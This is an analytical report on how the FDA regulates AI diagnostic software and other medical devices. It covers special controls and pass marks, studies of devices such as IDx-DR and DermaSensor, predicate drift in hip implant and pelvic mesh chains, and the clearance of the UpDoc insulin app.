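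Some measures also change with the population. In the trial, 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a population where 10% had the disease, only about 48% of positive results would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. A minimum for the percentage of positive results that are correct would have to specify how common the disease is among the people tested.

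When special controls set no minimum performance, a later maker has to infer the result it needs from earlier decision summaries or ask the FDA. Patients and doctors cannot tell from the regulation what minimum performance to expect, and outsiders have no fixed figure for checking whether the FDA treats competitors alike. A series of slightly weaker products could also lower the standard without any public decision to do so.

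The arguments for flexibility count against a single permanent number for all retinal software. They do not rule out a published FDA minimum for one use, such as detecting diabetic retinopathy in primary care, measured against reading centre grades. A more modest option would be to require each maker to set its own target before the trial and justify it. IDx set targets in advance, but the regulation does not require later makers to do so.

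### Risks missing from the table

A table of risks can lead to specific controls only for hazards that the maker or the FDA has thought of. The maker must cover risks that it reasonably should know of, so it cannot leave out an inconvenient one, but this duty does not help with a hazard that nobody has yet recognised.

IDx-DR also shows how a known problem can be left out of the table. A patient with a negative result may skip an eye examination that would have found a different disease. In the trial, the reading centre noted a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 people, and the software did not refer six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six would have some form of glaucoma. Another 13 people with possible signs of macular degeneration received negative results. The trial was not designed to measure such cases, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

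The FDA's table has no row for other eye diseases. The agency addressed them through the label, which warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should be checked for it separately. This may be reasonable for a product that never claimed to detect glaucoma. But the regulation does not require makers to test whether patients understand the warning or still get the separate check.

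The regulation does not expressly require makers to report results by race, sex or age. IDx checked all three and found no significant effect on sensitivity. A later maker could meet the controls as written without repeating those checks, though a reviewer might still ask for them.

For risks discovered after sale, the FDA relies mainly on general controls, especially the duty to report harm. This system works poorly for missed diagnoses, because if a patient's sight worsens a year after the software wrongly cleared them, nobody may connect the harm with the test. Hospitals and many outpatient facilities must report serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the Institute of Medicine notes that physicians' offices are exempt. IDx-DR was designed for primary care offices, so much of the reporting duty falls on the maker, which may never hear about the patient.

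The FDA can order postmarket surveillance for some class II devices, including those whose failure is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but the orders generally last no more than 36 months. If new information shows that the special controls are not enough, the agency can move the whole device type to class III. Before doing so, it must publish a proposal, hold an expert panel meeting and consider public comments.

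### Rules based on the first product

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it usually has detailed evidence about only one device of the new type. The Institute of Medicine warned that writing special controls takes a lot of work and that the necessary expertise may not exist for a novel device. Having the maker propose the controls makes this easier, but it also gives that company the first say over rules that its competitors usually cannot comment on beforehand.

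Some controls for retinal software reflect how IDx-DR worked in 2018. Its operators had no experience and needed training to take good pictures, so every maker of this type of device must now provide a training programme and test it. As worded, the regulation would require this even for software paired with a camera that positioned itself and took the pictures automatically. An unnecessary training programme is a small burden, but requiring a particular design could keep a better product off the market or require its maker to file a separate De Novo request.

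Broadly worded controls reduce that danger. EyeArt and AEYE-DS reached the market under the regulation without copying IDx-DR's algorithm, and users can still see how each product performed because its label must include the results. A regulation that specified the camera, the number of photographs and the algorithm's structure would have been easier to enforce but would have excluded more competitors.

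The broad wording also makes some of the first trial's best features optional for later makers. The regulation requires testing under the expected conditions of use, but it does not require an outside company to lock the software or an independent reading centre to grade the images. Whether a later product faces an equally demanding test depends on what its maker offers and what the FDA's reviewers ask for.

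## What De Novo orders for AI devices have required

In later De Novo orders for AI devices, the FDA required some good practices that it had left optional for retinal software. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates whether a hospital patient has sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or will develop it within 24 hours. In its order, FDA (2024) requires makers of such software to test it on data not used to develop it, give clinical reasons for their performance goals, and report results separately for relevant patient groups.

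The table compares six AI devices that the FDA authorized through De Novo. Its sources are the FDA's orders and decision summaries, the agency's announcement about Cognoa's autism aid (FDA), and CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021).

| Device and year | What the user receives | Main study | Main result | Notable requirement or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | Advice to refer the patient or screen again, with no doctor reading the images | 900 people with diabetes | Sensitivity 87.2%, specificity 90.7% | Maker must train operators |
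| ContaCT, 2018 | An alert about a possible stroke | 300 brain scans | Sensitivity 87.8%, specificity 89.6% | Maker must show that alerts improve triage |
| Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid, 2021 | A positive result, a negative result or no result for autism | 425 children | Sensitivity 98.4%, specificity 78.9%, when it gave a result | Not a stand-alone diagnosis |
| Paige Prostate, 2021 | The most suspicious spot on a tissue slide | 16 pathologists, 527 slide images | Cancer detection up 7.3% on average | Pathologist reviews the slide first |
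| DermaSensor, 2024 | "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" for a skin lesion | 1,005 patients, 1,579 lesions | Sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 20.7% | Only for lesions a doctor already finds suspicious |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore, 2024 | A risk score and one of four risk categories | 746 patients | Ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about 81% of the time | Maker must monitor performance after sale |

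All six produce a type of output that the maker fixed in advance, such as a score, a category or a location. None of them generates free text or answers questions.

### Requirements that recur

The rules for ContaCT and ImmunoScore both require a hazard analysis, tests of accuracy, and a label that describes where the product may perform poorly. For software like ContaCT, the maker must also describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. The ImmunoScore order requires less detail about the algorithm's design and more about the data. The label must give the sources, sample sizes and patient demographics of the data used for development and testing.

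Human factors tests are also common. DermaSensor's maker ran one with 15 primary care doctors and 15 physician assistants and nurses. According to the decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, all 30 understood what the device is for, when not to use it, and that it should not be the sole basis for diagnosing skin cancer. The test was a simulation, so it cannot show whether they would keep to those limits in a busy clinic.

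The rule about separate test data allows some overlap in hospitals. ImmunoScore's maker trained the algorithm on 2,366 patients from three hospitals, then checked it on 366 patients from four hospitals before fixing the final version. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the decision summary, describes the three hospitals in the final study as independent of the earlier ones, but it also lists two of them among the hospitals that supplied the 366 patients. Those two contributed 376 of the 746 people in the final study. The maker may well have kept the patients separate, which is all the order requires. But results from a hospital whose data helped to tune the software may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a new one.

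Doctors at the treating hospitals decided which patients had sepsis, although the FDA recommends outside reviewers. To check for bias, the maker had doctors from other hospitals review extracts of the records for 70 of the cases. They agreed with the original doctors on 68.

Results for subgroups can be too sparse to be useful. In DermaSensor's main study, 97% of participants were white. People with the three darkest of six skin types had only 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles in total. The device detected ten and the doctors eight, which the FDA called "suggestive of a margin of safety". A difference of two lesions is very weak evidence. The FDA addressed the gap partly by having the label advise doctors to rely mainly on their own clinical concern when deciding whether to refer suspicious pigmented lesions in this group.

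### Pass marks, published and withheld

ImmunoScore had to reach an AUROC of 0.75, and it scored 0.81. AUROC measures how well software ranks patients with a condition above those without it, and guessing would score 0.5. ContaCT's decision summary gives its results and reports that they exceeded the targets for sensitivity and specificity, but the FDA redacted the targets, so competitors can't tell what ContaCT had to achieve.

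FDA can set a binding minimum even when products vary a good deal. In March 2026, it required two kinds of skin cancer aid to detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the maker can clinically justify a lower figure. The maker must also show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it.

These rules came from a reclassification rather than a De Novo order, and they cover devices for dermatologists and others with similar training. DermaSensor belongs to a separate type, for doctors without that training, so the 90% minimum does not apply to it. In its main study, it detected 37 of 41 melanomas and severely abnormal moles in people aged 40 and over (90.2%, with a confidence interval from 76.9% to 97.3%). A rule that required the whole interval to lie above 90% would have been much harder to satisfy than one that required only the measured rate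 to do so.

### Software that alerts a specialist

ContaCT checks brain scans from people with a suspected stroke for a blockage in a large artery. If it finds signs of one, it sends an alert and a compressed preview of the scan to a specialist's phone. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way.

The FDA reasoned that mistakes would do little harm under this arrangement, because a patient whose blockage the software missed would receive the same care as before, and a false alarm would take only a little of a specialist's time. According to the decision summary on Innolitics, there were "no major risks". The maker, Viz.ai, did not have to run a reader study, in which doctors judge the same cases with and without the software. It tested the software on stored scans from two US sites, and about half of the scans showed a blockage.

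The main benefit of ContaCT was speed. It took an average of 7 minutes from scan to alert, whereas radiologists in ordinary care took 59 minutes to notify the specialist. The comparison covers only the 44 scans in which the software correctly found a blockage and the hospital had recorded when the radiologist notified the specialist. The FDA acknowledged that this selection could bias the result but thought the gap was too large for bias to explain.

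The comparison also covers only the time until the alert. ContaCT's 7 minutes were almost entirely computing time, and the study did not measure how soon a specialist would look at the phone or whether patients would be treated earlier. The FDA relied on published research for evidence of the benefit to patients, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life.

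Under the regulation's definition of the device type, a radiologist still reads every scan. The software may not remove a scan from the reading queue or point to a location on the image, and every patient receives ordinary care by default. A product that let hospitals skip the radiologist when the software found nothing would fall outside this type.

The FDA's reasoning is weaker if doctors change how they work. A radiologist who expects an alert for every blocked artery might leave the other scans until later. The FDA's risk table includes delays to other patients' scans and improper use of the alert as a diagnosis. The agency relies on design testing and labelling to control both risks, but neither measure shows how radiologists behave after a year with the product.

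The FDA later granted a De Novo request for Viz HCM, which similarly notifies users when an electrocardiogram suggests hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. According to the De Novo summary, users must not substitute the results for a full evaluation of the patient (FDA).

### Software that advises a doctor

When software assesses a particular slide or lesion, the relevant test is whether doctors do better with it. Paige Prostate is used after a pathologist has reviewed a slide of prostate tissue. If it detects anything suspicious, it marks the one spot most likely to contain cancer, according to the intended use listed on Innolitics. The algorithm alone had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%.

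The 16 pathologists in the study detected more cancers with the software's help, and their specificity changed by a statistically insignificant 1.1% (Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*). But the study did not evaluate the software's effect on patients' final diagnoses, which doctors usually base on several biopsies (CLP's *FDA authorizes software that can assist prostate cancer diagnosis*).

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion and analyses what scatters back. In its main study, 30 primary care doctors scanned lesions they found suspicious, without seeing the device's results. Biopsies identified 224 of the lesions as high-risk, meaning cancers or severely abnormal moles. The device flagged 214 of them (95.5%), compared with 83.0% for the doctors. It also flagged 1,074 of the 1,355 benign lesions. Only 17% of its positive results were correct, hardly more than the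 14% of all lesions in the study that were high-risk. Negative results were more informative, since only 10 of 291 were wrong.

One of the study's two main targets was a combined sensitivity and specificity above 100%, which shows only that a device does better than chance. DermaSensor's total was 116% and the doctors' was 137%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DermaSensor, which was set to miss very few cancers. At the same sensitivity, the doctors would have correctly cleared an estimated 9% of benign lesions, while the device cleared 21%. The FDA accepted the low specificity because missing a melanoma is much worse than making an unnecessary referral.

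The maker also ran three reader studies using images of lesions. In one, 108 doctors referred 91.4% of cancers when they had the device's output and 82.0% when they did not. Their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4% with the output, so they also made more unnecessary referrals.

Doctors sometimes followed the device when it was wrong. In a study of 77 doctors that concentrated on pigmented lesions, its output led them to correct 248 mistaken decisions not to refer, but also to change 49 correct referrals into missed diagnoses. The balance is clearly favourable, but doctors cannot be relied on to catch the software's errors.

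Negative results were also unstable. When doctors in a repeatability study scanned the same lesion twice, a negative result was repeated on the second scan only 46% of the time. The FDA found this acceptable given the clinical results, and the label includes the figures.

### Software that gives no result

Cognoa's device helps doctors diagnose autism in children. It can also give an inconclusive result when it has too little information for a positive or negative one, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the device's accuracy figures hard to interpret.

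In its announcement, the FDA reported a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 78.9%, with one false negative among 122 children with autism and 15 false positives among 303 without it. These figures imply that the device gave a result for only about 63 of the children with autism and 71 of the others, just under a third of the whole group. It correctly identified about half of the children with autism, and doctors had to assess the rest without its help. The rules for this device type require a statement that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic, according to Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*.

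Caption Health's software for measuring how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat has a similar safeguard. It scores the quality of each ultrasound clip and tells the user if none is good enough for an estimate (FDA).

### Taking pictures and predicting disease

Caption Guidance, an AI device that FDA authorised in February 2020, helps medical professionals take ultrasound pictures of the heart before any diagnosis is made. It was the first device FDA authorised with a change control plan, which lists changes the maker may later make without a new application. Its label must warn that only qualified professionals should interpret the pictures (Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*).

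Other devices predict disease, such as Clairity Breast, which estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to have or develop breast cancer within five years. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025) reports that it was the first AI tool to receive a De Novo grant for doing this from standard screening mammograms alone. Under the order, which calls the product Allix5, radiologists should look at its output only after they finish interpreting the mammogram (FDA). The software does not detect cancer or recommend care, according to Innolitics. Such a prediction is harder to check in use than a diagnosis because it can take up to five years to learn whether a low estimate was justified.

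The FDA has also created a device type for software that estimates the outlook for men with prostate cancer from biopsy slides. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines the software as an aid that doctors use alongside other clinical factors.

### The doctor as a safeguard

Of the six devices in the table, only IDx-DR works without a doctor's judgement of the case. Its maker tested it in clinics with novice operators. Viz.ai tested ContaCT on stored scans, excluding those with technical faults such as missing slices, so its test resembled ordinary use less closely. ContaCT's sensitivity was almost the same as IDx-DR's, but the diseases differ too much to compare the two scores directly.

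An expert panel that advised the FDA on skin cancer devices in 2022 thought that sensitivity and specificity requirements should be higher for stand-alone products than for those that support a doctor. It also wanted separate thresholds for dermatologists, primary care doctors and members of the public.

Most of the panel thought the FDA did not yet know enough to write special controls for skin cancer aids, even those for trained doctors, and wanted more evidence from real-world use. The FDA disagreed, partly because the devices only supplement a doctor's judgement. It also answered concerns about relying on just two authorised products by noting that data from a single device can be enough under the De Novo provisions. The final rules cover products with fixed algorithms. The FDA thought an algorithm that changed during use would very likely fail the comparison with existing products.

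The doctor's role can reduce how much evidence the FDA needs, which gives makers a reason to describe their products as aids. The wording of the intended use matters most when users have little time or expertise to question the output. ImmunoScore's order lists overreliance as a risk to health, and requires a human factors assessment and a screen that gives users the information they need to interpret the score. However, the device's main study did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the score than without it.

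### Patient outcomes

None of the six main studies randomly assigned patients to care with or without the software. They measured how accurate the software or its users were, not whether patients recovered better.

ImmunoScore's study came closest to measuring outcomes, because it recorded deaths and admissions to intensive care. None of the 232 patients in the low-risk category died in hospital, compared with six of the 33 in the highest category. But the maker calculated the scores from stored records and blood samples, and no doctor acted on the scores. The results show that sicker patients tend to get higher scores, but not that using the scores saves lives.

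The same limitation affects the FDA's response to the software's most worrying errors. The software put seven patients with sepsis in the low-risk category, which could lead a doctor to delay treatment. The FDA noted that none of the seven died and only one went to intensive care within 24 hours. Seven patients are too few to establish a low death rate. They also received ordinary care, so their outcomes are little evidence of what would happen if a doctor saw a low score and waited.

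DermaSensor's main study recorded no adverse events, but it did not count missed cancers or false alarms as adverse events because the device's results did not affect anyone's care. In actual use, a missed cancer would count as one.

A randomised trial is not necessary for every device. If research has already shown that faster treatment helps stroke patients, a maker can reasonably rely on that research and concentrate on showing that its software saves time. A shorter study in working hospitals could address much of the remaining uncertainty about what people do with the output.

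The FDA limits what makers have to prove by authorising narrow uses. Doctors may use ImmunoScore only if they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and the maker has not validated it for intensive care. DermaSensor covers three common types of skin cancer in people aged 40 and over, and doctors should not use it on palms, soles or scars. Paige Prostate is intended for use with one named model of slide scanner, and Clairity's software analyses images from two named mammography systems.

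### Duties after sale

ImmunoScore's order requires the maker to measure performance after sale, which the special controls for ContaCT and IDx-DR do not. The maker must have a plan for detecting changes in performance, identifying their causes and assessing their effect on safety and effectiveness. It must also have a procedure for telling users how well the device currently performs, so hospitals don't have to rely indefinitely on figures from the original study. But the order doesn't set a level of decline at which the maker must withdraw or correct the product, and the plan doesn't have to include sending the monitoring results to the FDA.

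The FDA required the maker of DermaSensor to test the device further after it went on sale, in groups representative of the US population (Practical Dermatology, *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, 2024). This testing could supply some of the missing evidence on melanoma in people with darker skin, though these cases are rare and may take years to collect.

The 2026 rules for skin cancer aids also require makers to study how their products perform in ordinary practice after sale, a change the FDA made in response to its expert panel. The agency can waive this requirement if it decides that the evidence from before sale is sufficient, so it may grant the waiver before any doctor has used the product in practice.

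## How predicate chains drift, and what the recall evidence shows

A device cleared through 510(k) can itself become a predicate, so a chain of comparisons that starts with a De Novo grant can continue for decades. Each comparison may involve only a small change, but the newest device can end up very different from the only one the FDA judged on its own evidence. This gradual departure is called predicate drift.

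A chain that begins with a De Novo grant at least starts from a device for which the FDA found reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Many older chains start from devices that were already on sale in 1976, which makers could use as predicates even though no one had been required to test them. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) points out that many predicates "have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness" and that some are no longer in use because they performed poorly. Showing that a new device is as safe as one of these predicates does not establish how safe it is for patients.

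The Institute of Medicine committee that reviewed the 510(k) system in 2011 thought the test itself caused this problem. It concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness while clearance depended on substantial equivalence, and recommended a new system. It did not conclude that devices on the market were generally unsafe.

### How small differences add up

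Suppose the first device of a type fails in 2% of patients, and each new device fails 10% more often than its predicate. The second device fails in 2.2% of patients and the third in 2.42%. After *n* comparisons the failure rate is 2% × 1.1ⁿ, so it passes 4% at the eighth comparison and reaches 5.2% at the tenth. Every maker in the chain could truthfully say its device was nearly as good as the last one, but patients with the eleventh device face more than two and a half times the original risk.

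The equivalence test does not allow a 10% increase, but trials of ordinary size cannot detect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 2.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group. Detecting the difference between 2% and 5.2% would take only about 530 patients in each group. A trial comparing the newest device with the first would therefore be practical, but the maker only has to compare its device with a predicate, which may be the most recent product in the chain.

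The same calculation works for diagnostic software. IDx-DR missed about 13% of cases in its trial. If each successor missed 10% more cases than its predicate, the tenth would miss 33%. The regulation for retinal software sets no minimum score. A fixed minimum, like the 90% detection rate for some skin cancer aids, would limit the decline no matter how many products were in the chain.

This kind of drift is not inevitable, because makers usually try to improve on older products, and improvements can cancel out losses. If each device failed only 5% more often than the last, the failure rate would take 19 comparisons to pass 5%. The comparisons could fail to prevent such a rise, and the same arithmetic applies to successive AI models if a regulator accepts each one for being nearly as safe as its predecessor.

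The way a device is used can also change along a chain, as well as how often it fails. A later device may go into a different part of the body, or patients may use it at home without the doctor who supervised the earlier version. These changes can't be expressed as a percentage, and a reviewer who compares a device only with its immediate predicate may not see how far the use has shifted.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

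DePuy's ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant (both the ball and the socket are metal), became the best-known case against clearance by comparison after the company recalled it in 2010. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its predicate chains and found 95 different devices.

A maker can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as whole ones, so a chain can branch. For example, it may compare the ball of a new hip implant to one older implant and the socket to another. The FDA's rule against split predicates does not prevent this, since all of these products are meant to replace a hip joint. But two parts that worked well in separate implants may wear badly against each other.

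More than 500,000 patients in the United States received metal-on-metal hip implants, most of them between 2003 and 2010, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012). These implants failed more often than those made of other materials, and nearly 50% of one type failed within six years.

Small losses at each step are unlikely to explain why half of all implants failed within six years, which is far worse than anything in the arithmetic above. The hips are better evidence of a second weakness, which is that a comparison can miss a large difference if nobody tests the new device in patients for long enough. A hip has to last for many years, and a laboratory test before sale may not reproduce how it wears in a patient who walks on it every day.

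Metal-on-metal hips were high-risk devices, but they could use the 510(k) route because the law let makers of some older types of class III device use it until the FDA formally called for full applications. Rita Redberg, one of Ardaugh's co-authors, said in a statement from UCSF (2013) that many patients and even physicians did not know how many devices were on the market without clinical data on safety and effectiveness.

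### From hernias to the pelvic floor

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops against the wall of the vagina. Surgeons can insert mesh through the vagina to support the weak tissue and hold the organ in place. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) uses FDA records to trace which earlier products these devices were cleared on, and finds 61 devices whose clearance ultimately depended on two older ones.

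In 1985, the FDA cleared Mersilene, an Ethicon mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. In 1996, it cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen Sling with Mersilene as the predicate. Mersilene's makers had developed it for hernias, and nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*.

Surgeons had some reason to accept the comparison. Polypropylene mesh had worked well in hernias that form at surgical scars, and some doctors regarded prolapse as another type of hernia (*The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*). The success of narrow mesh slings for urinary incontinence also encouraged surgeons.

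In guidance issued in 1999, the FDA asked makers of new mesh for its tensile strength and the pressure at which it burst, but not how it held up under repeated strain. Researchers at the time knew too little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor to say how strong a mesh should be. A mesh could therefore match its predicate on every requested test and still be unsuitable for use in the pelvic floor.

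ProteGen left the market after complications rose, including cases where the mesh wore through the vaginal wall. Products that had relied on it remained on sale (*Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*). Heneghan and colleagues searched for ProteGen's clearance number and found 22 associated clearances, and those products had served as predicates for others.

None of the 61 devices had clinical trial evidence in its 510(k) application. The researchers also looked at 33 mesh products that had later featured in randomised trials, and found clearance dates for 29 of them. For all 29, the first trial appeared after clearance, with a median delay of five years and a delay of 14 years in one case. Surgeons and patients had to decide in the meantime without knowing whether mesh was better than an ordinary repair. A later Cochrane review of 37 trials found that permanent mesh might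 make prolapse less likely to return but led to more repeat operations and bladder injuries.

The FDA began to warn about some meshes in 2008, after reports of harm increased (*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*). In 2011 it raised concerns about mesh for prolapse in particular, and in January 2012 it ordered makers to carry out safety studies. Heneghan and colleagues followed up all 119 orders in March 2017:

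| What happened | Orders |
|---|---|
| The maker stopped selling the device | 79 |
| The maker changed the device's stated use, so the order no longer applied | 26 |
| The maker was carrying out a study | 11 |
| The maker had gone out of business | 2 |
| The device was not a vaginal mesh | 1 |

The 11 active orders led to only seven studies, because some makers covered several orders with one study. The studies had 2,756 participants in total, and no study had reported results. Makers could lawfully avoid a study by withdrawing the product, which protected future patients but left women who already had the implant without an answer about its risks.

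In January 2016 the FDA moved mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair to class III. In April 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh (BMJ).

Heneghan had worked as an expert witness in a lawsuit over a medical device, so a sceptical reader might want other evidence. But the FDA's clearance records are public, and other researchers have since mapped the network of meshes and found similar links. The family tree may well be too small, because the researchers could have missed products that had left the market.

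The same tree includes a tape for urinary incontinence that cited ProteGen and that the FDA cleared in 1998. Heneghan and colleagues accept that evidence suggests slings of this type are safe and effective, so a device can turn out well despite a poor predicate. The fault in the mesh chain was that the FDA had no clinical evidence to tell the good devices from the bad ones before surgeons implanted them.

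### What recalls can and cannot prove

Researchers have turned to recalls to study how often clearance by comparison goes wrong, because individual disasters do not show this. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 devices that makers had recalled because of life-threatening harms. Heneghan and colleagues, who cite the study, report that the class III devices among them had often reached the market through 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval.

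That finding is a good argument against letting high-risk devices use the 510(k) route. It is much weaker evidence against the route as a whole, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval. Suppose 98% of devices came through 510(k) and 2% through premarket approval, and 510(k) devices accounted for 80% of serious recalls. Devices with premarket approval would still have about 12 times as many serious recalls per device. That comparison would be unfair to premarket approval, which handles heart implants and other products whose failures are more likely to be serious.

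Studies that compare 510(k) devices with one another avoid part of this problem. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reports that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate that was under recall at the time, and that a device was more likely to be recalled if its predicate had a current or past recall.

This is the most direct evidence that problems pass along a chain, but there are other possible explanations. Some types of device, such as drug pumps, may be recalled more often than others, so both the predicate and its successor would be at higher risk. The two devices may also come from the same company and share its manufacturing weaknesses. And many recalls concern a bad batch or a labelling mistake, which have nothing to do with how the FDA compared the designs. To show that the comparison was at fault, researchers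 would need to establish that the successor failed because of a feature it had inherited.

Recalls also undercount some failures. Mesh and metal-on-metal hips caused harm for years before most of them left the market. A diagnostic product may never be recalled for the cases it misses.

Doctors and other outsiders can rarely check whether a new device is as safe as the older ones it was compared with. In a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, only 17.5% had any published research, according to the scoping review. Heneghan and colleagues cite a study of 43 new implants that the FDA cleared in 2008. These had 1,105 predicates in total, or about 26 each, and public evidence supported the claim of equivalence for only eight of the implants. The FDA may have seen more data than it published.

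### The case for comparison

Unlike hip implants and mesh, many of the products the FDA clears fail in ways that are minor or easy to notice. A new trial for each would be expensive, and doctors would learn little from it. A laboratory can measure an ordinary thermometer's error directly in an afternoon. The scoping review notes that premarket approval takes more time and money than clearance, and that some researchers think stricter requirements could hold back new devices.

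Once good evidence shows that a treatment works, it may also be hard to justify a trial that gives some patients an inferior alternative. A company that makes a slightly different version can rely on the earlier evidence and concentrate on what it has changed. The 1976 test was meant to allow this. It works when someone has tested the original properly, laboratory tests can measure what matters, and failures appear soon enough for the maker to correct them.

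Mesh met none of these conditions. Heneghan and colleagues recommend compulsory clinical trials for implants and a public register that links each implant to its evidence. Their proposal would not change the requirements for the thermometer. A long enough trial would have caught the ASR hip's failures, but a short one might have ended before they began.

### Better predicates and fixed criteria

The FDA has tried to limit drift without changing the statutory test. In 2019 it introduced an option for some well-understood types of device, such as urinary catheters. A maker still names a predicate, but it can show that its device meets the FDA's published performance criteria instead of testing the two products side by side. The tenth device in a chain then has to meet the same criteria as the first, so small losses cannot build up in anything the criteria measure.

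The option depends on experts already knowing what to measure. In 1999 the FDA could have set a minimum strength for mesh, and makers would have met it, but a strength test would not have shown whether the mesh was suitable for the pelvic floor.

In draft guidance from 2023, the agency also advised makers to prefer predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or recalls caused by their design. This could discourage a company from citing a product like ProteGen after its withdrawal. It would do less to discourage citing one of ProteGen's descendants, because the maker checks only its immediate predicate, not the whole chain.

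### UpDoc and its predicate

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients enter their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, voice or chat, and receive instructions on how much insulin to take next.

UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). A large language model is an AI system that produces and responds to ordinary text. The FDA's published documents on the December clearance refer to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but never mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the announcement might concern a later clearance that was not yet public. It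 also cites 2024 reports that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4. The product the FDA cleared in December therefore probably contained a language model.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, a phone app that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose. Patients enter their readings on a keypad or send them from a glucose meter. In the summary accompanying FDA's letter, UpDoc's maker states that d-Nav has had no design-related recall and that UpDoc had no clinical testing. The maker relied on software and cybersecurity tests and on human factors studies with patients and healthcare providers.

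The conversation is strictly limited. A healthcare provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. A separate part of the software calculates each dose from those settings. If a patient reports a symptom the treatment plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, even later changes that the agency authorised in advance must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

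### From doctors' calculators to a talking app

d-Nav had its own predicate, and the records allow the chain to be followed back at least to 2000.

| Cleared | Device | User | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | PDT DoseCalculator | Not stated in the public listing | Calculates doses for photodynamic therapy, which uses light to activate a drug |
| 2001 | TRxF Intelligent Dosing System | Trained clinicians | Calculates the next dose of any drug |
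| 2008 | My Insulin Doser | Patients at home | Calculates the next dose of insulin |
| 2019 | d-Nav | Patients at home | Sends new insulin doses to a phone |
| 2025 | UpDoc | Patients at home | Collects readings and symptoms by voice or chat and gives insulin instructions |

The biggest change came in 2008, when My Insulin Doser gave patients at home the same algorithm used in the 2001 system. The earlier system was for trained clinicians, and its indications for use, in the file released by FDA, warned that no medical decision should rest "solely upon the results provided by this software program". The maker's summary for My Insulin Doser, reproduced in Innolitics' *INTELLIGENT DOSING SYSTEM FOR INSULIN-MY INSULIN DOSER*, lists only two modifications: the product was for a single patient and for insulin alone. But the summary's comparison table shows that the user had also changed from a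 healthcare professional to a person with diabetes.

The maker did submit evidence. It tested whether 55 people could understand the instructions, and it described a study in which nursing home residents switched from tablets to insulin with the algorithm's help. But a patient in a private home, unlike one in a nursing home, may be alone when something goes wrong.

d-Nav went further in 2019 by changing a patient's dose without the prescriber's agreement to each change, although the prescriber still set up the treatment and could monitor it. Its file contains no clinical trial data (Innolitics' *d-Nav System*). By the time UpDoc arrived, its maker could truthfully describe home use and automatic dosing as things the predicate already did.

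UpDoc also inherited a strange classification, since all five products come under a regulation for calculators that estimate normal lung function. The FDA listing puts these calculators in class II under "performance standards", and Innolitics points out that the regulation lacks the detailed special controls found in newer De Novo regulations. The FDA has a separate device type for software that adjusts insulin therapy, but UpDoc used its predicate's older type. A chain of comparisons can therefore carry forward outdated rules as well as a design.

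### Does UpDoc stretch equivalence?

There is a good case that UpDoc has the same intended use as d-Nav. Both are prescription products that help adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a healthcare provider's plan. Their dosing rules differ. d-Nav raises a dose at most once a week, while a provider using UpDoc can allow an increase every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. d-Nav generally limits each change to 20%, with a higher limit for some increases. UpDoc's limit is also 20% by default, but the provider can change it. Raising insulin faster increases the risk of low blood sugar, but a doctor could prescribe the same schedule without any software.

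The technology is the harder part. The comparison table in the FDA's decision summary lists only two differences between the products, the supported types of insulin and the plan for later changes. UpDoc's own summary is more candid and includes voice and chat among the "key differences".

One argument for equivalence is that both products face the same basic risk, a wrong reading leading to a wrong dose. A patient can mistype a number on d-Nav's keypad, and human factors tests can measure such errors on either product. If the language model only turns speech into numbers for a fixed calculation, it does not decide the dose. If the system also repeated each number and waited for the patient's confirmation, it would catch many mistakes.

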